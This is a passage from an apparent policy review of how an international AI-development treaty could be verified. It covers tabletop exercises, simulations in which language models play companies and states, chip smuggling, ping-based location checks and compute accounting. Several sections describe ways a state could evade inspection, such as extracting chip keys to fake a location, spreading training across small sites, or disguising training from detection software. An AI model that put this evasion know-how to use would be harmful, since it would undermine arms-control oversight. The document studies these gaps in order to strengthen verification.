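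A government that found unexplained chips in a rival's territory would face a similar choice between confrontation and cooperation. The players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres. A treaty could include comparable measures for suspicious inspection results. For example, both sides might briefly switch off a disputed site while inspectors examined it, which would be useful whether the owner had cheated or made a bookkeeping error. The exercise did not test such a measure, because the script revealed the culprit after a week and there was no accused government to object.

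### Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe also ran tabletop exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. They were more senior than the participants in most AI games, and their governments would probably join an agreement without leading it.

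Their crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it had no such leverage over the new model.

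The officials had to decide when the attacks amounted to a national crisis, whether to restrict the model, and how to protect vulnerable systems. They had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on the developer's account, which might have been biased. They wanted independent technical expertise in government, and saw public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from companies.

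Their difficulty would also affect an international agreement, because a government that cannot check a company it finances would struggle to assure another country that the company was complying.

The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wider sharing could help more countries defend themselves, but it could also reveal what a government knew and where it was weak. States would face much the same trade-off in sharing the data that a compute registry needs.

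The officials also found negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. They asked for thresholds agreed in advance because without them they spent time debating what kind of event they were facing. The MIRI draft gives an accused state only days to explain itself, but a cabinet that had never rehearsed the procedure could still spend weeks of the response window deciding whether the explanation was good enough.

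### What would test verification

None of these exercises tested verification. The RAND scenarios included no agreement and no player on the other side who could have broken one. The AI Futures games are much freer, so a player could presumably have announced a pause and continued in secret. But the account of the first game, the only one here in which governments agreed to pause, describes no covert project, inspectors or disputed findings. It is evidence that a powerful and determined United States could get an agreement signed in that game, but not that inspections would have kept the parties in compliance.

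A longer game might have tested the agreement harder. If the pause began when open research was nine months from superintelligence, a covert project as small as the one in Plan A would need about ten and a half years to get there, by the same rough method as before. A pause intended to last as long as possible would have to hold for many years while such covert work continued, and a single session may end before cheating would benefit the cheater.

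To test verification, an exercise would have to begin with an agreement in force and give every government its own room and private information. Each government would secretly decide whether to divert chips, how many, and where to put them. The facilitator would need to keep a record of every chip and set the rules for detection before play, preferably based on technical evidence. The AI Futures games already keep rough track of compute. In "Optimal China", the AIs in one company's data centres went from 20% of the world's AI population to more than 50% at one point.

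Inspection results should also be wrong some of the time. Suppose inspectors report an anomaly in 60% of turns when there is a hidden site, and in 10% of turns when there is none. A US team that initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a covert project should raise its estimate to 60% after one anomaly, or lower it to only 10% after a clean report. If it restarts its own programme after one anomaly, there is a 40% chance that it has destroyed the agreement over a false alarm. If it waits for a second anomaly, its estimate rises to 90%, but a team that is cheating has gained another turn. Players would have to choose which error to risk while the accused team, guilty or innocent, offered an explanation.

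Such a game would also need to give players a reason to cheat and, unlike Intelligence Rising, a reward for keeping the agreement. Organisers could give players written priorities and vary them between sessions to see how much they matter.

One session would still reveal little. If players broke the treaty in 60% of games with weak inspections and 30% of games with strong ones, organisers would need about 40 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 12 players and two hours per game, the 80 games would take 1,920 player hours, somewhat more than RAND's first 52 exercises took. RAND has since run hundreds of exercises and could manage this many, although it could hardly fill every place with senior officials.

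In August 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged US policymakers to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking the inputs to AGI. It also recommended a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against China's AGI development. If the players are told for certain what China is doing, the organisers will learn how Americans respond to a proven threat. The players would face a decision much closer to a treaty member's if they were given incomplete and sometimes wrong tracking data.

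## Simulations in which language models play the actors

In a few hours, language models can play the 80 games that a controlled test of verification would need. As of early December 2026, no published simulation appears to combine an international AI agreement with inspectors or a chip registry. Existing simulations cover competition for chips, obedience to a regulator and the choice between safe and unsafe development. Other exercises provide evidence on whether a model told to act as a government behaves like one.

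### Four companies competing for chips

In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (2026), DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L present an open-source game about the race to AGI. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models play the companies that made them. Each company has compute, capital and influence, and four scores for its outlook, including risk tolerance and transparency. The United States and China also have these resources and scores, but no model plays them. Their compute grows by a formula, and a panel of models adjusts their outlook scores.

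Each turn represents a year. It begins with growth in national compute and sometimes a shock, such as new tariffs on AI hardware. Each company then chooses up to two of seven actions without seeing what the others choose. It can buy chips, speed up the building of power and data centres in its country, invest money, build influence, publish a narrative that shifts someone's outlook, weaken a competitor or lobby its government. One panel checks that the plans obey the rules, and a company whose plan breaks them may revise it twice before losing its turn. After the game carries out the plans, a second panel scores the companies and the state of the world, and a third updates the two governments' outlook.

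All three judging panels consist of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model, so DeepSeek is the only player with no judge from its own model family. Claude improved most in the test runs, but this result would be more convincing if the judges and players came from different model families.

The game caps the world's compute at 5,000 H200-equivalents (the H200 is a later version of the H100), far less than real AI companies own. At most half of American compute and 80% of Chinese compute can go to AI. If each country had 2,500 chips, the three American companies would share 1,250 and DeepSeek would have 2,000. The software enforces these limits, and the companies always report their actions truthfully. Because nobody can hide chips, the game cannot show what happens when verification is imperfect.

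The companies can send each other short messages, and the runs with messaging scored higher for global prosperity. But none of the seven actions lets a company sign a treaty or make a commitment that others could verify. The developers suggest adding contracts with penalties for breaking them.

The developers' most informative result is that companies' restraint depended on what the scoring rewarded, much as the result of a formal game depends on its payoffs. A company's total score combines a formula that favours resources with the judges' rating of its behaviour. Companies bought compute and invested when the formula counted for more, but communicated more honestly and showed restraint in buying compute when the rating did. The developers ran the game dozens of times, but only for three turns each, which is too short to show whether cooperation lasts.

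### Developers, regulators and users

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator that can punish violations. Three copies of one model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play a user, a developer and a regulator. The user decides whether to trust AI, the developer whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator whether to be strict or lenient. The table gives the payoffs when the user trusts AI. Being strict lowers the regulator's payoff by *k*, which is 0.5 or 5, and catching a violator adds a reward, *b*.

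| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 4 − *k* |
| Complies | Lenient | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Violates | Strict | −0.4 or 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 − *k* + *b* |
| Violates | Lenient | −0.4 or 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

If the user does not trust, nobody gains anything, and a compliant developer and a strict regulator still pay their costs.

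A developer that violates the rules saves 0.5 but pays a fine of 1.5 if the regulator is strict. With a trusting user, it should therefore comply if the chance that the regulator is strict is above one third. But once developers comply, a regulator does better by being lenient, which makes violations profitable again. Treaty inspections could weaken in the same way if years without a violation made the inspectors' budget look wasteful.

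Buscemi and colleagues also tested conditional trust, in which users know the regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is strict. A lenient regulator then gets a payoff of 0. If being strict lowers the regulator's payoff only slightly, a strict regulator facing a compliant developer gets 3.5, so cooperation is stable. If it lowers the payoff a lot, the same regulator gets −1 and would rather be lenient.

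Evolutionary game theory predicts which strategies spread when people tend to copy those who do well. In single-round games, the two models' choices departed from these predictions in different ways.

| Setting | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users ignore the regulator's reputation | Usually trust, violations and leniency | Mostly distrust, with mixed behaviour by developers | Similar to GPT-4o when strictness is cheap; trust and compliance when it is expensive |
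| Conditional trust, cheap strictness | Cooperation | Mostly cooperation | Distrust, violations and leniency |
| Conditional trust, expensive strictness | Cooperation fails | Mostly cooperation | Distrust, violations and leniency |

Making trust conditional on enforcement thus helped with one language model and hurt with the other. Repeated play can sustain restraint in RAND's model, but over ten rounds here, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative, while Mistral's cooperated less at first but then recovered. Giving one player a personality, such as making a developer cautious or a regulator strict, mostly led to distrust and violations with both language models. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the training data contain a lot of mistrust of institutions, but they did not test this.

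Both models are now well out of date. The design also says little about detection, because a strict regulator catches every violation.

### Newer models in an AI race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a race between AI companies, with no regulator and no communication. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2025 experiment. In each round, a company moves forward one step if it develops safely or one and a half steps if it develops unsafely, which also brings a higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader wins a prize of 100, or shares it in a tie. The winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which it developed unsafely.

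Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both companies are always safe, each has an expected payoff of 59. If one is unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize at a 10% risk, and its expected payoff rises to 99. But if the rival copies it in the next round and both then return to safe development, they tie, and the first company's expected payoff falls to 54. A rival that notices and responds can therefore make a small violation unprofitable. In this game the rival always notices, because each company sees the other's move after every round.

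The comparison with people uses data from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an online study by Domingos and Han. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. If these models played governments in a treaty simulation, the choice of model could affect the results more than the terms of the treaty.

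A model can also have an average similar to that of human players and still behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all of them among the human players. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the patterns, although its average was the closest to the human one. Nearly all the Claude sequences fitted one of two patterns, both of which began with mutual restraint.

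Players also differed in what they responded to. A rival's previous move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 would choose next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind. The threat of retaliation sustains an agreement only if players respond to what their rivals do, so a treaty might hold between two copies of one model and fail between two copies of another.

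Role descriptions had an even larger effect. Describing a company's executive in the most risk-seeking terms rather than the most cautious raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's risk preferences, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. The effect of a sentence describing a government as bold or cautious could therefore be large enough to hide any effect of better inspections.

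Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the larger models, which may do much better. A treaty simulation could avoid the problem by having ordinary software keep the chip register, just as the race software tracks each company's progress.

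### What happens when an agreement is on the menu

Another difficulty is that a model may choose a treaty simply because it is listed as an available action. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) replayed 121 cases in which a model playing one organisation had accepted a proposal from another. The model took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the full proposal, and 40.5% when the prompt merely listed the action as an option. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, so the proposals' arguments seem to have added nothing.

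International cooperation was just as sensitive to the instructions. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese members. When the prompt included a request for a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. If half the runs of a treaty simulation ended in a US-China agreement, readers would need to know whether the prompt had suggested one. A designer could compare runs that list the treaty as an option with runs in which the models must propose it unprompted.

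*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI providers competing under a regulator that can audit them. The audits are only advisory in every reported run, and the providers' prompts never include what the regulator has done, so providers can notice an intervention only through its effects. Such a simulation is a poor test of whether inspections deter cheating, because deterrence works only if a potential cheater knows that inspectors may catch it.

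The software's record-keeping would suit a treaty game better. It separates public facts from those known to one actor, and keeps the true state of the world out of every prompt. A simulated government could therefore know about its own hidden chips while its rival saw only an inspection report.

### A language model as Russia

The clearest evidence on whether models behave like states comes from military exercises. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT playing Russia. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort.

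The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, penalised escalation and required the model to make one national decision per turn. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage of the boarding. The attachés recognised this mixture of deniable pressure and legal argument as typically Russian, and it caused them to disagree about how to respond.

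They and four outside experts on Russia found the model's temperament less convincing. It was consistently logical and never made a nuclear threat, whereas the experts expected more volatility and personal risk-taking from the Kremlin. It also tended to increase pressure in measured steps whatever NATO did. Some of its facts were wrong. For example, it offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell there.

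Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and notes that the prompt described Russia's institutions but not Putin's personality. The exercise had no human team playing Russia for comparison, so its evidence is a small group's judgement of what looked plausible. An earlier exercise, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), did compare human and AI versions of the US National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. The human team tried to raise the stakes, while the AI played defensively.

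The model's Russia also carried out its plans without corruption, poor communication or late supplies. In a treaty simulation, a government like this would be unrealistically good at running a covert project, because no engineer would reveal it and no official would lose the paperwork. Inspectors often depend on such lapses. Inspections might also be too easy to negotiate in the simulation, since a calculating player could accept a visit that a real leader would refuse as humiliating.

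### Calibrating the players

Other experiments have produced much more aggressive play. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which influenced the design of the four-company game, frontier models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated nuclear crises. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson had expected results similar to Payne's, but the players used nuclear weapons only when the side with the extra weapons was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

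League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference mattered. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. The same design would suit a treaty game. If a simulated China cheats after the prompt tells it to win the AI race, the result is weak evidence about whether the real China would cheat.

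Their second proposed study would examine when models reason about a situation and when they reproduce historical events. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a party to an AI treaty might repeat the course of Cold War arms control, even where chips behave quite differently from missiles. The third study would test whether the findings hold across models.

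Even a large study of several models needs a benchmark outside the models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 games of a bargaining crisis over Greenland, played by eight models, but no people played the same game for comparison. League and Dawson suggest checking AI players against human players, historical cases and mathematically optimal play. These checks could expose a badly biased player, but they would not establish how a government would behave under an AI treaty that has never existed.

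Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tests theories of international relations on AI players, but its stated aims do not include showing that models mirror states. League and Dawson agree that games played only by models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight a war. They think the models are still worth studying because teams of people and AI systems may make future decisions. If two governments asked AI advisers to interpret a gap in a chip register, a model's tendency to see cheating where there was none could endanger the agreement, even if no human official had the same tendency.

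## Whether cheating could be detected: technical and arms-control evidence

All these models and games need a probability that cheating will be detected, and their designers have mostly had to invent one. Real inspectors would have to find undeclared chips, check what the declared chips were doing, and persuade somebody to act on the results. Researchers have studied each task, but mainly in theory, because no state has yet opened its data centres to inspectors under an AI treaty. The closest field experience comes from chip smuggling and nuclear inspections.

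### Finding undeclared chips

An inspector can search for hidden buildings or try to account for every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller. The clearest sign from above is the cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | View from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres |
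| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more. That figure comes from a test of software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study using public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make the search harder, and they do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

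Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have steady loads too. A government running a covert project could also order the utility to falsify its records.

Accounting for chips starts from factories and sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Plan A predicts that governments would locate 98.5% of chips, which would leave only about 300,000 of today's total missing, but governments could demand records that public researchers never see. Finding out who owns a chip is also easier than finding out where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked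 only for large sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing verification on chips, partly because a developer may be able to train one model across many data centres. A covert project with 500,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of 100 buildings, all too small for satellites to find reliably. But it would have 100 sets of builders, technicians and guards who might talk. If each site independently had a 3% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 95%.

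### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define an enforcement breaking point as the training threshold, or an equivalent measure, below which a policy stops working. Policies for finding hidden sites reach that point first, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

Suppose such a model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, and a covert project spends a year training it. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, the project needs about 79,000 H100s, which satellites would probably find unless the owner hid them well. If better algorithms cut the number of operations required to a third each year, the project needs about 8,800 chips after two years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. It needs about 980 after four years and about 110 after six. A cheater who hid 1,000 chips when the treaty was signed would therefore have enough to train the model four years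 later without acquiring more.

The MIRI draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which about 80 H100s could reach in a year. Satellites would not be useful for detecting so few chips, so the draft has to rely on tracking chips and restricting research from the first day. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set limits as high as 10²⁷ operations, which gives inspectors more time before satellites stop being useful.

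Keeping new chips inside the system is less sensitive to the threshold, since every advanced chip comes from a handful of factories that governments could shut down in the worst case. Cutting power to monitored chips is likewise a last resort for preventing their misuse. The eight proposals in the review focus more on misuse than on finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't conclude that all researchers should switch to detection, because progress there may be harder.

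Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what would happen after inspectors found a violation.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

US export controls offer a rough test of detection, because the US has been trying since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. It is more than twice the most that Plan A projects China would divert undetected, although the smugglers had more time.

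Epoch AI used two kinds of evidence to estimate how many chips were smuggled. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents going missing from legitimate supply chains, and reports about Chinese dealers give some idea of how many were on sale. CNAS (2025) had earlier found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the data were patchy.

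Investigators cannot count the smuggling cases they miss, so Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate, with a central value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the reported cases were genuine, a 10% rate would imply 3 million smuggled H100-equivalents and an 80% rate would imply 375,000. Epoch AI narrows the range of totals by discounting doubtful allegations and averaging in the evidence from dealers.

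The same uncertainty carries over to treaty models. If the detection rate of 10% to 80% is the chance of exposing a two-year operation, it corresponds to between 0.004 and 0.067 findings per month. Gan's main example requires 0.032 at the start of the pause, so export enforcement could be several times too weak to sustain that agreement or twice as strong as necessary.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, closely resembles the registry balance worked out earlier. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of 50,000 does not show where the missing processors went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

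Customs records can expose gaps of this kind without a site visit. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes, including purchases by universities. These methods work because the buyers left records. Dealers in China have little reason to hide, since selling restricted chips is legal there, but a state running a covert project would be more careful.

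Smuggled chips would also complicate a new register. If China did not declare them, the shortfall would appear only in the records of countries such as Malaysia or Singapore, so inspectors would have to reconcile the registers of many countries, including some that had never planned to build frontier AI. They would also need to record who uses the chips, since some are used remotely. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

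### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling has increased interest in chips with built-in location verification. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise about a study of ways to check chips' locations by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study assessed whether physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and remote geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four conditions. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million cases, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

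In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, then times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore that quickly. If somebody moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because an overloaded network can also cause a delay.

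*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The main weakness is the secret key that identifies each chip. MIRI's *Summary* (March 2026) warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key and use it to fake the chip's location. A computer in Singapore could then respond to the servers' pings as if it were a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that chips in transit or in a warehouse do not respond to pings, so a chip that doesn't respond might be in storage, broken or stolen. The paper proposes using pings to find anomalies and sending inspectors to investigate them.

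Congress is considering whether to require such checks on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which negotiators were considering for the annual defence bill in November. That version would give companies up to a year after enactment to comply and let the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections instead of pings. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But one of the bill's sponsors says Nvidia told him privately that it could implement tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*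 (2026).

A treaty would need more than export checks, which mostly involve American chips whose designers want to keep their licences. China would have to build similar checks into the chips its own companies design, and the United States would have to believe that those companies had not kept copies of the keys.

### Checking how declared chips are used

Four large reviews examine whether inspectors could tell what declared chips were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares what states could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such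 as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The other two are MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and a review by Ansari, which rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use.

| Review | Possible now | Needs development | Time needed | Adversary assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Checking that states pool resources as promised | Rules on computations in data centres | Up to five years of serious effort | States that use AI for secret work and can train across small sites |
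| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secure chips, data taps and sensors | Depends on progress with listed research problems | States determined to hide violations |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | On-site inspections and cameras | Most other methods | Years; under two for one device that could be added to existing chips | Well-resourced states |
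| Ansari | Inspections, cloud companies' records and rough power monitoring | Meters in chips, proof of training and off-switches | 18 months to 4 years of research, then 4 years of deployment | Companies, non-state groups and states, assessed separately |

The reviews largely agree that the work done by people can start now, but that most of the equipment is not ready. However, the reviews are not independent, because the Oxford report shares one author with the six-layer study and another with MIRI's review, and Ansari draws on the same literature. No one has seriously tried to defeat the most important devices. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but say it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

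Their timetables differ mainly because they involve different hardware. Engineers might add a monitoring device to existing chips within a few years. Putting the same function inside new chips means designing them, manufacturing them and waiting for them to replace the old ones. That would take five and a half to eight years on Ansari's figures, far longer than the 19 months a pause can last in Gan's main example. If total computing power keeps doubling every nine months, chips made before the change would provide only about 2.5% of it after four years. But a treaty that capped chip production would slow the replacement, so inspectors would have to rely on older, less secure chips for longer.

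#### How much computing inspectors must account for

MIRI's review describes a method called compute accounting. The owner keeps a log of what each chip did, and inspectors check enough of it to show that the unchecked chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The necessary precision depends on the size of the site and the training threshold.

Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 5%, at 40% efficiency, is enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below a limit of 10²⁷, but it exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, for which inspectors would have to account for almost 97%. With a million chips, they would have to account for 99.97%. A strict threshold therefore makes it harder both to check declared chips and to find hidden ones.

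Software can already recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar measurements. One set of classifiers that Ansari describes was 95% accurate when operators were not trying to fool it. A cheater could make training look like ordinary use, and nobody has systematically tested how well the software would detect training disguised in this way.

Combining detection methods should help. If six methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88%. With only the three methods that rely on people, it would be 66%. In practice, those three might fail together, because a government that staffed a secret project with loyal employees would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

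#### What a state could do to its own chips

Ansari divides attackers by their resources. Companies would mostly try to alter software or disguise their work, and existing security features could stop many of them. A well-funded non-state group might also disrupt a chip's voltage or infer its secrets from its power use. A state could open a chip in a laboratory and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Inserting a hidden flaw at the design stage or in the factory would work better for a state, because the flaw would affect every chip in the production run.

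Ansari concludes that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's safeguards. Someone could still break into it, but would leave traces that an inspector could find. Inspectors would therefore still have to visit, but less often.

### The conflict between transparency and security

Proving compliance can reveal information useful to an enemy, a risk that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. A list of data centres would let inspectors plan visits, but it would also identify targets, and the MIRI draft would allow members to attack data centres after a violation. Power measurements could reveal how fast a military programme was growing. Logs detailed enough to expose forbidden training might also reveal the owner's best methods.

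Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that these problems make one another worse. If inspectors see less, more doubt remains about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more access, which exposes more secrets. Advances in AI would increase the pressure, because better software could extract both more evidence of cheating and more sensitive information from the same records. Two governments might agree to share data they consider safe, then find a few years later that it revealed far more than they intended.

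Harack and colleagues suggest a technical way to reduce the conflict. Simple verification devices in each data centre would pass information to a separate, jointly checked data centre, which would run the tests without disclosing the underlying models or data. Both governments would have to trust this shared data centre and everything in it. They could inspect its hardware together before use, but a flaw that both sides missed could expose the secrets of every declared site.

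Nuclear history gives some reason for optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker argues that privacy-preserving inspections could reduce the secrecy problem for AI chips to one that states have managed before. These inspections would depend on technology that the four reviews describe as unfinished.

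### What nuclear inspectors achieved

Baker reviewed inspections under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear test bans. The strongest widely used system of each kind has no known major failures, and together they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

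The IAEA's earlier, weaker inspections concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret facilities. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting the country. Governments responded by giving the IAEA much wider authority to investigate undeclared sites. A compute register could fail in the same way if its inspectors only counted declared chips.

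The early IAEA system missed some nuclear weapons programmes, but all of them were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, so the world had time to correct the mistake. The response window for AI may be much shorter. The IAEA reaches its conclusions about each country roughly once a year (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*), while the two countries in Gan's model start with a 12-month window that then shrinks.

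Krawec describes the accounting behind those conclusions. A nuclear facility lists the type, quantity, location and form of all its material. The IAEA compares the list with earlier reports and its own measurements to check whether any material has been lost or diverted. An AI version would list the chips and other equipment in each data centre. Chips should be easier to count than uranium, which may be in powders, gases or solutions, but Krawec rates the idea as having low feasibility at present because no international body has the authority to demand such lists. A public database of news reports, patents and shipping records would be much easier to create, since nobody would need a government's permission.

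In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 during a two-day research event at Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre.

In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47% of cases. These figures measure what governments were willing to write into treaties, not how well the inspections worked.

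A US-China agreement would probably follow the bilateral pattern at first. Under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This arrangement might suit chip factories, since there are few of them and every new chip has to leave through a gate.

For a wider treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which an agency the size of the IAEA could plausibly cover. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Inspecting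 all of these would mean covering roughly 8 to 23 times as many sites as the IAEA does.

### Acting on a finding

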